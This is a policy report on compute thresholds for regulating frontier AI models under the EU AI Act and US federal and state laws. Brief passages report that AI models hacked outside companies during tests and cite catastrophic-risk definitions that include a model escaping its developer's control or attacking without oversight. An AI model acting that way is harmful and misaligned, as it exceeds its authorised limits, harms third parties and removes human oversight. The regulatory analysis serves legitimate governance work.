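A regulator could start from the least capable model it thinks deserves scrutiny and set the threshold just below that model's training compute. Heim and Koessler argue that the regulator should judge the finished product, such as ChatGPT, rather than the pre-trained model, because users and attackers get the finished product. They also suggest a safety buffer of perhaps a factor of ten, since better post-training could later make a model of the same size more capable. They cite research estimating that such improvements are equivalent to using 5 to 20 times more training compute.

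If GPT-4 is the least capable model of concern, a buffer of 5 gives a threshold of about 4 × 10^24, and a buffer of 20 gives about 1 × 10^24. The European threshold of 10^25 leaves a buffer of only 2, which is about enough to absorb an error in the estimate of GPT-4's training compute but leaves little room for later progress in post-training.

A threshold can also be based on how many developers an authority can supervise properly. Every notification comes with test results, and Clark pointed out in 2024 that governments would have to hire people able to interpret them. An authority with staff for eight developers would have chosen 2 × 10^25 from the table above, which would have excluded Aramco, Huawei, Inflection and Nvidia. This method keeps the workload manageable, but the threshold then depends on the authority's budget and has no direct connection to danger. It also becomes outdated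 quickly as more models exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

A threshold can be based on cost by choosing a sum that small companies and universities cannot afford to spend on one training run. At 10^18 operations per dollar, $10 million buys 10^25 operations and $100 million buys 10^26. Some start-ups can afford the lower sum, since Clark guessed that the French company Mistral had already spent more than that on Mistral Large. Epoch AI estimates that training that model took 1.1 × 10^25 operations. Cost gives some indication of a developer's ability to comply with the law but very little of what the model can do, so it is better used to check a threshold than to justify one.

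### Missing dangerous models or burdening harmless ones

A low threshold imposes duties on developers whose models turn out to be harmless, and a high one misses some dangerous models. Heim and Koessler distinguish three ranges of thresholds, which in 2024 were roughly 10^26 to 10^27 (above the frontier), 10^25 to 10^26 (at the frontier) and 10^24 to 10^25 (below the frontier). The lowest range gives the largest margin of safety. It also imposes the largest burden, part of which falls on regulators, who have to check what the companies report.

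The right balance depends on the duty. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, B the harm that the duty would prevent if it is, and K the cost of the duty. The duty is worth imposing when:

p × B > K

If larger models are more likely to be dangerous, a notification requirement should start at a lower compute threshold than a programme of testing and security, because notification costs less. Suppose the preventable harm from a dangerous model is $1 billion. A $10,000 notification is worthwhile if at least one model in 100,000 is dangerous, but a $5 million programme is worthwhile only if at least one in 200 is. These amounts are invented, and nobody can yet supply real ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable and therefore favours using compute only as a first filter, as do Heim and Koessler.

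It is also easier for an authority to correct the error of covering a harmless model than the error of missing a dangerous one. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has a strong incentive to point out the mistake, and the authority can then lift the duties, whereas the authority may not know that a dangerous model below the threshold exists. This favours a low threshold wherever developers can quickly get harmless models exempted.

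Some proposals apply the same reasoning to several thresholds. Pistillo and colleagues describe a model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, that would require developers of smaller models to register and run standard tests, and those training with 10^26 FLOP or more to have a safety plan and a permit. The EU similarly requires documentation from 10^23 FLOP and adds risk management from 10^25.

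The European and American thresholds of 2023 seem mismatched to the duties they trigger. The American order mostly required reports, which are easy to produce, yet its threshold was ten times higher than the European one, which triggers requirements for testing, risk reduction and security. A defender of the EU could reply that its threshold creates only a presumption, which a provider can contest. The American threshold is harder to defend on these grounds, since reports on a handful of existing models would have been little burden, and the government would have learned from them what the current frontier looked like.

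The burden of regulation alone cannot determine the threshold, because people disagree enormously about how much harm is at stake. In October 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a moratorium on training above 10^24 FLOP, which would impose the most burdensome possible duty at a threshold below GPT-4's training compute. That makes sense only if the potential harm is vast, and their paper was about human extinction.

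## How does the EU's presumption of systemic risk work?

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable in the world unless the provider shows otherwise. For example, a hypothetical company in early 2027 plans a language model with 120 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, which comes to 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP by the 6PD formula. It expects to use another 2 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, for a total of about 1.6 × 10^25. The company has 10,000 H100s, a tenth of the cluster described earlier, and will sell the model in Europe.

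### Capability is the legal test

Article 51 classifies a model as carrying systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Training compute is only evidence of capability. The Commission may add benchmarks and other indicators, but in its July 2025 guidelines it recognised only compute as a trigger for notification.

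A very efficient developer might match the world's best models with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Its model would have high-impact capabilities under the wording of Article 51, and the European Commission holds that the duties apply from the moment a model meets that condition. Article 52 also appears to require notification of any such model. The guidelines, however, don't require this developer to notify, because its compute never reaches the threshold. The developer could therefore owe every duty without the Commission knowing that the model exists. In practice, the Commission would probably have to find the model and designate it.

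### Notification before training

Once the company has planned the run and reserved the chips, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it completes both steps on January 10, the deadline is January 24. Its filing must give the estimated compute to two significant figures, here 1.6 × 10^25, and describe how the company calculated it. Providers submit these filings through EU SEND, a platform for confidential documents, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

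If a training run starts on March 1 and passes 10^25 FLOP on about March 30, the model doesn't meet the compute condition for the heavier duties until that later date. But the guidelines also expect providers to assess risks throughout a model's life, which the Commission considers to start with the large pre-training run. A cautious company would therefore begin assessing risks on March 1.

The timing is harder for a company that plans to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and will decide about reinforcement learning later. Under the guidelines, it should notify if it can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to reach the threshold. Erben and colleagues had proposed notification when a company commits resources to pre-training, and had asked for more clarity on how certain the company must be. The guidelines largely settle when to make the estimate but don't specify that certainty.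 Since notifying is a small burden, a company in doubt has good reason to do it.

### Rebutting the presumption

The company can contest the classification in its notification. It must show that, because of the model's specific characteristics, the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. The most direct way is to show that the model will not match the most advanced ones. The company may also argue that the model presents no systemic risk for some other reason, but safeguards don't count. If the model could help someone build a weapon, the company can't avoid classification by promising to block such requests, but it can use the blocking to meet the duties that follow classification.

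In January the company has no finished model to test, so it must forecast the model's test scores, for example from the results of smaller models. The Commission strongly advises providers to also include anything else that affects capability, such as the model's design, training data, the tools it will use and the length of text it can handle. The company bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

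The company might still have a good case. The Commission does not treat "the most advanced models" as a fixed level of capability, and it will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. The company's model, at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is just above the threshold, while Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, released two years earlier, is nearly 30 times the model's compute. In December 2023, the same amount of compute would have put the model close to GPT-4. As the frontier advances and the threshold stays fixed, more models just above 10^25 FLOP should be able to rebut the presumption.

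Their number would depend on how close to the frontier a model must be to count as one of the most advanced, which the guidelines do not define. Erben and colleagues suggest using compute thresholds to identify the top 10 to 20 models. By that standard, a company whose model ranked thirtieth would have a strong argument against the presumption, unless better training methods had given the model capabilities well beyond what its compute suggests.

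The Commission decides whether to accept the company's arguments. Before rejecting them, it must send the company a draft decision, hear its reply and give it access to the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and contesting the classification does not suspend the duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments in June, the company has owed the duties since March 30. If it accepts them in June, the duties end when the company learns of the decision, but the company has already borne the cost of complying for more than two months. A company that files early could avoid that cost if it receives a favourable decision before March 30.

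After the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the company must notify it again if the facts change substantially, for instance if further reinforcement learning makes the model much better than the company forecast. The company must also do so if it discovers that its original information was substantially wrong or incomplete. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

A company that does not contest the classification at the start may find it difficult to do so later. Article 52 lets it present arguments "with its notification", but gives the right to request reassessment only for models that the Commission has designated under Annex XIII. A company that accepted the classification in 2027 would have no express way to request reassessment in 2029, even if dozens of better models were on the market by then. This seems more like an oversight than a policy, because a model can fall behind the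 frontier however it was classified.

A provider can rebut the EU's presumption of systemic risk, but it has to do so at the start, with forecasts, while the duties continue to apply. The option to rebut therefore helps a company with an unusual model and a good legal department more than a start-up that trained a mediocre model. These limits weaken the argument that the European threshold is acceptable because it creates only a presumption.

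### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can also classify a model that never reaches 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts and had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

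Annex XIII requires the European Commission to consider criteria besides training compute, including the quality or size of the training data, the forms of input and output, the model's autonomy, its access to tools, and the number of business and end users, as summarised in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*. Under the Annex, a model is also presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. The Commission has said that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. This matters for AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text.

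Suppose a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP runs office software for 15,000 European businesses, sends their payments and edits their databases with little supervision. Its training compute would not bring it to the Commission's attention, but its reach and autonomy would be arguments for designation. Its reach alone might not be enough, because the Commission has to judge the criteria together.

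The Commission can refine the criteria through secondary legislation, but it has apparently delayed that work. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (February 2026) reported on an internal document that listed the designation criteria among the rules the Commission had "de-prioritized". According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), it was unclear whether this ruled out adoption that year. The Commission can use Annex XIII without further rules, but a provider below the threshold has little guidance on how much autonomy or how many users would be enough for designation.

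The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it as required. It can fine the provider, and the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. Failing to notify therefore gives the provider no legal advantage, though it may delay compliance if the Commission does not find out. The table compares the three routes, using the European Commission's *Article 52* and the guidelines.

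| Route to classification | When the duties begin | How the provider can contest it under Article 52 |
|---|---|---|
| The provider notifies a model above 10^25 FLOP | When the model passes the threshold | Arguments submitted with the notification |
| The Commission discovers a model that the provider failed to notify | When the model passed the threshold | No express right to reassessment |
| The Commission designates a model under Annex XIII | When the provider learns of the decision | Request for reassessment after six months, based on new facts; again six months after each refusal |

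### Duties and the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires a company whose model carries systemic risk to evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously. The company must also assess and reduce the model's risks, including those that come from developing, selling or using it. It must report incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay, and it must secure both the model and the hardware it runs on.

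Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or who inside the company is responsible. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, provides much of this detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only the small number of providers with systemic-risk models, according to the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

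A company that follows this chapter writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages systemic risk in general, and a Model Report on the particular model. It sends both to the AI Office. The company must also consider what its model could do autonomously and as part of an agent.

Commitment 8 of the Code covers a company's internal organisation. The provider must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and giving assurance that the work is adequate. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses these requirements and includes a checklist for the part it describes as most in need of clarification, the assignment of roles. In the invented company, the manager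 in charge of releasing the model on time would need a colleague with the authority and resources to check the risk work.

The Code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance. Other providers must explain how they will comply by different means, and the Commission judges whether those means are adequate. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, but it still has the same legal duties for any systemic-risk model it sells in the EU.

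The role of outside evaluators is still developing. In the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the AI Office reported on a workshop about their qualifications and independence. In the Commission's *Call for participants*, the office asked experts for advice on "embedded" evaluations.

### Lighter duties for other general-purpose models

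If the company had planned a much smaller model, trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, it would not have had to notify the Commission. It would still have had to keep technical documentation for the authorities and explain the model's abilities and limits to businesses that build on it. It would also have needed a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training data. A company based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

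Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters and design public do not have to supply the documentation or appoint a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary of training data. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a provider that trains its next open model a little longer can become subject to the documentation and representative requirements as well as the safety duties.

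The 10^23 FLOP figure for deciding whether a model is general-purpose carries much less weight than the 10^25 threshold. It comes from the Commission's guidelines, not from the Act, and is only an indication. A provider whose model exceeds it can still consider what the model does when deciding whether it is general-purpose. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech. The model meets the indicative criterion because it produces text and was trained with ten times the specified compute, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. A model below 10^23 FLOP can also be general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks.

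The provider makes this judgement itself and has no general duty to report the result. The Commission can ask for the provider's documentation, but only once it knows the model exists.

### How far this amounts to a registry

For systemic-risk models, the Commission receives much of what a registry would hold. By the time the invented company releases its model, the AI Office has the company's compute estimate and the method behind it. If the company follows the Code, the AI Office also has its safety framework and Model Report. Providers submit serious incident reports later through the same platform. They also have to update their documentation throughout a model's life, so these files should stay current after release.

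Much less information is public. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, sixteen months after the provision began to apply, the Commission does not appear to have published an official list. Article 52 sets no deadline for the first list. It also does not require any details beyond the models themselves, so the Commission could publish names without developers' compute figures.

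Even a complete list would omit models whose providers successfully rebut the presumption and, apparently, models that a company uses only for its own research. The rules apply to models that a provider places on the EU market. The European Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. For the company described earlier, which trained three models and released one, the EU's list would show the released model, and might show the other two if the company relied on them to run its services.

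The Act also creates a separate EU database of high-risk AI systems. It covers finished systems in sensitive areas such as employment and law enforcement, regardless of how much compute was used to train the underlying model. If a recruitment firm built a tool for ranking job applicants on the invented company's model, the firm would register its tool in that database, and the model developer would notify the AI Office about the model. The rules for high-risk systems apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

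### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office relied on cooperation. It promised to treat signatories of the Code as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to demand information and require corrective measures. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026), so a provider with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

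The Commission first used these powers within weeks. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the first requests to August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that a Commission spokesman had confirmed them by August 26.

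More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the AI Office. The other went to companies including developers of some of the most advanced models, and covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring models after release. Mätzler similarly reports that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

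The AI Office called these letters "simple" requests for information, but a provider of a general-purpose model that ignores one, or answers it misleadingly, risks the same maximum fine as for breaking the underlying rules. Under some other parts of the Act, companies may ignore a simple request. If a provider's answers are not good enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

The requests followed several incidents in which AI models hacked outside companies during tests. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but in October cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identified OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

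Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was reviewing the replies by October 11 and notes that a request does not establish a breach. Neither Arab48 nor Mondaq mentions a fine under these rules or a provider that disputes its classification. Such a dispute could easily go unnoticed, because Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish its decisions on rebuttals. There is also no official list, so outsiders cannot tell whether an unlisted model has been cleared, overlooked or not yet added.

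Models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025, including any in Epoch AI's count of 33, have until August 2027 to comply, which also limits the Commission's enforcement for now. The Commission can fully enforce the rules sooner against newer models, which are also likely to be more capable.

The AI Office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for businesses that build on general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. An employee could use the first to tell the Office about a training run that the company had failed to report.

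How the Commission will use its powers is partly a political choice. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted regulators to concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models without waiting for a major incident. The Commission also faces pressure from Washington. When it fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

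Staffing is the more practical constraint. Earlier in 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A report by Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The Office's staff may have to examine a rebuttal for any of them while also checking the safety work on the models that matter most.

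## What do the United States, South Korea and China require?

The United States has no federal statute that imposes duties based on training compute. From October 2023 to January 2025, an executive order required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs, including planned ones. No American rule since has required as much. California and New York kept the order's threshold of 10^26 operations, and South Korea uses the same number. China has a national register that lists hundreds of AI services, but companies must file when they offer a service to the public, regardless of how much compute the model took to train.

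### The federal reporting scheme

Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect information from two groups. Companies developing or intending to develop powerful general-purpose models had to report on that work. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began with a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. In September, it published a proposal in the Federal Register (2024) for a permanent system of quarterly reports.

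Under the proposed US rule, a company would have had to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations that was under way or planned for the next six months. It would also have had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum speed above 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second. The order had set the network speed at 100 gigabits per second and covered only machines in a single data centre. The proposed rule dropped the single-site condition, so a company could not have avoided reporting a cluster by splitting it between two neighbouring buildings.

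The example cluster of 100,000 H100s has a combined peak of 9.89 × 10^19 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, just under this limit, and about 2 × 10^20 with 8-bit numbers. The proposal did not specify a number format, but "theoretical maximum" suggests the faster one, so about 50,500 H100s would have been enough to reach the limit. A cluster of that size, running at 40% of its 8-bit peak, reaches 10^26 operations in 29 days. Under the cluster rule, the government would therefore have learned who could carry out a reportable run within about a month, including cloud companies that rent out chips but don't train models themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) mentions cloud providers alongside developers.

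Notifications would have been due by email on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. BIS would then have sent each company questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct any incomplete answers and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. After its first filing, a company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this every quarter, but could have stopped after seven such quarters in a row.

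The questions had to cover four topics:

- training that was planned or under way, and the physical and digital security around it;
- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team (adversarial) tests, and what the company had done in response;
- anything else about safety, reliability or risks to national security.

This list does not include the number of operations, the number of chips or the dates of the run, although BIS could have asked about them under the first topic. BIS promised to keep the answers confidential. It estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that the survey would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one person.

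BIS had to present the scheme as a study of the defence industry because the bureau's authority came from the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about the country's capacity to supply its military. It argued, for example, that the government could not use a model in military equipment without knowing how the developer had tested it. That is a good reason to ask about a finished model that the armed forces might buy, but a weaker one to ask about every large training run a company plans.

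The quarterly dates would have worked well for companies that plan far ahead, but less well for those that already have their chips and can start quickly. If a company decides in February to start a run of 2 × 10^26 operations on September 1, it reports the plan on April 15, and BIS has its answers by early summer, before training begins. If a company decides on May 1 to start the same run on June 1, its first notification is not due until July 15. On the example cluster with 16-bit numbers, the run ends on about July 30. Even if BIS sends its questions on the day it receives the notification, the answers are not due until August 14, after the model is finished. Under the European rule, which gives a provider two weeks from the point at which it can foresee crossing the threshold, the company would have had to notify in May.

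President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. Congress had never passed a law specifically requiring the reports, so a new president could end the requirement without congressional approval.

### California's duties

California's SB 53 does not require developers to announce training runs to the state, and the state keeps no register of developers. Any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. They must send the office a summary, normally every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The Attorney General can seek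 up to $1 million per violation. From 2027, a state department must review the law's definitions every year.

Some of the reporting therefore covers models that a developer never releases. A company that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses it only to write its own software does not have to publish a transparency report, because it has not deployed the model to anyone else. If the company is large, it must still give the state a summary of its assessment of the risks of that internal use. The state could learn about the model from this summary, but only after the company had assessed it, and the summary need not say how much compute the company used.

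California and New York both define "catastrophic risk" narrowly. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* gives New York's definition as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without human oversight; or a model that escapes the control of its developer or user. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that California uses the same definition, and that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

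The European rules cover far more kinds of harm than those of the American states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists large-scale manipulation and violations of rights among the risks that the EU includes and the states leave out. A developer could publish an excellent framework under California's rules without addressing either risk.

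According to CSIS, California's legislature amended SB 53 in July 2025 to make developers hire a third-party evaluator, but removed that duty from the final text, which only requires them to disclose whether they used one. Unlike New York's law, SB 53 protects employees who report dangers.

### Registering in New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final version, which is closer to California's law, on March 27, 2026. A company must register if it meets three conditions:

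- it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun to and intends to use that many;
- it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year;
- it develops, deploys or operates such a model at least partly in New York.

A company headquartered in California or Paris is covered if it meets the third condition. National Law Review also mentions an exception for qualifying academic research at accredited colleges and universities in New York. Because the revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, a developer that first passes $500 million in 2027 would become a large developer at the start of 2028.

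Companies register with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT has told them to register through its online portal by January 1, 2027, when the law takes effect. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported in September 2026 that Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act, was the office's first full-time employee, although staff from elsewhere in the department were already working on the law.

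Section 1428 (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026) lists what the filing must contain. A company must report names, addresses, contact persons and its owners. A privately held company lists everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or who held one in the previous five years. If the company or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it lists only those with at least 50%. The state will therefore learn much more about the owners of a private start-up than about those of a large listed company, which often has no majority shareholder.

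A developer must renew its statement if it transfers ownership of a frontier model. The statement does not have to list models, so an official comparing the old and new versions might not be able to tell which model was transferred unless DIGIT adds a question about it.

The department divides the full cost of administering the Act among the large developers in "pro rata" shares, so there is no fixed registration fee. Section 1428 does not specify whether the shares are equal or depend on revenue or some other measure. If, hypothetically, the office cost $10 million a year and eight companies registered, equal shares would be $1.25 million each. For a company with barely more than $500 million in revenue, that would be 0.25% of revenue and more than three times a full year of daily fines for not filing. Skipping registration would not save the company money, because it would owe its share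 as well as the fines.

Infobae reports that the penalties for breaking other parts of the Act are higher, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A state spokeswoman would not explain how the state would pursue companies that fail to register. The state Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17.

DIGIT will receive more useful information from the Act's other reports than from registration. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one occurred or learning facts that give it good reason to believe so. The report gives the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert the police or another competent authority within 24 hours. Members of the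 public can report suspected incidents too. Once a year, DIGIT will publish a summary of the incident reports, along with its observations on the safety of frontier models and any recommended changes to the law.

New York has also arranged technical help from a new research centre at Binghamton University, which has $55 million in donations and capital. The centre will independently evaluate advanced systems and work with DIGIT to review developers' safety frameworks. This could partly make up for the Act's lack of compulsory outside checks. According to CSIS, the original bill included such checks, but they met fierce opposition. Reviewing frameworks does not by itself give the centre a right to inspect a company's unreleased models.

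### Illinois and compulsory audits

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual outside audits. These begin in 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect. In most other respects, the law resembles those of California and New York.

How much the audits add will depend on what the auditors examine. If they check only whether a developer kept its own commitments, a company with vague commitments will pass easily. Suppose one developer promises to run a named set of tests on every model before release, to see whether it helps with biological weapons, and skips one of the tests. Another promises to test "where appropriate" and runs no tests at all. An auditor would find a breach by the first developer and perhaps none by the second. In a stricter audit, auditors would also judge whether the commitments were good enough, but they would need an agreed standard for that, and none is well established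 for frontier models.

Similar bills are before the legislatures of Michigan and Massachusetts. Michigan's would require third-party evaluations, while the Massachusetts bill, like SB 53, would only require developers to disclose whether they used them. CSIS finds that the strictest state bills have failed and that the ones that passed largely require what leading companies already did. The laws that passed are therefore easy for those companies to comply with, but change their behavior less. The laws' main effect may be to stop a company from quietly abandoning its practices when competition increases.

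### Federal pressure on the states

The Trump administration wants to replace the state laws with a light national framework. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states whose laws the administration considers onerous. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and to block one, a court would have to find that it conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Congress could override state laws much more reliably, because a valid federal law can do so expressly.

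The US federal government became more interested in frontier models in April 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House briefly considered having the government review models before release, but the executive order that followed in June created only a voluntary arrangement for giving the government early access to models.

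On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum found in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* that the bill's rules for frontier models closely followed the three state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it pre-empted state law so broadly.

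### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a more focused bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two other Republicans and two other Democrats. It would create a federal register of large developers and a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to run it. The table compares the register in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) with New York's.

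| | New York RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Financial test for registration | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
| Information filed | Names, addresses, owners, contacts | Names, addresses, owners, contacts |
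| Renewal | Every two years, or after a material change | Every year, or after a material change |
| Payment | A share of the cost of administering the whole Act | A fee that covers the cost of the register |
| Penalty for not filing | $1,000 a day | $10,000 a day |
| Start | January 1, 2027 | One year after enactment, or 90 days after a developer qualifies, if later |

The spending test would cover some companies that New York leaves out. A start-up with $200 million in yearly revenue that has spent $3 billion on AI in three years would register with the federal government but not with New York. An established firm with $2 billion in yearly revenue that has spent $600 million on AI would register only with New York, even if one of its models passed 10^26 operations. Spending seems the better guide to which companies are working at the frontier, but the $50 million revenue condition weakens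 the test because it could exclude a company that spends billions on training before it sells anything.

The FRONTIER Act's introduced text misprints the compute threshold as "10✖26", which is 260 operations. Only the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives it correctly as 10²⁶. The bill's wording may also delay coverage of a company's first run of this size. It covers a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, but defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than the threshold amount. The company could therefore argue that it has no frontier model until the run passes 10²⁶ operations, which would take the example cluster 29 days. California and New York, by contrast, expressly count compute that a developer intends to use. The Under Secretary could later raise the FRONTIER Act's threshold by regulation, but could not lower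 it.

Every frontier developer would publish transparency reports and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also need a published safety framework and an annual audit of whether they follow it. The third tier is "very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months. They would have to hire a government-licensed "independent verification organisation" to report at least every six months on whether their framework and risk controls are adequate. This directly addresses the problem of vague commitments, but the organisations would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a standard that leaves them a great deal of discretion.

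The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend training, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Penalties could reach $10 million per violation per day. The register would not list models or training runs, so the Secretary would have to learn about a dangerous run from an incident report, a quarterly summary of internal risks or a verification organisation, which only the very large developers would have to hire. The power to stop a training run would be easier to use alongside advance reporting of the kind BIS proposed in 2024.

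The bill would prevent states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The sponsors' summary cites SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors, set rules for their own purchases and apply their general laws. Their attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue for penalties. Registration, safety frameworks and audits would start only a year after enactment, so immediate pre-emption would leave developers without those duties for that year.

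Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, called the bill imperfect but a step that could pass this Congress, in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees on July 23, 2026, the day it was introduced. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

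Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying a model, and those who did not would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill faces the same deadline.

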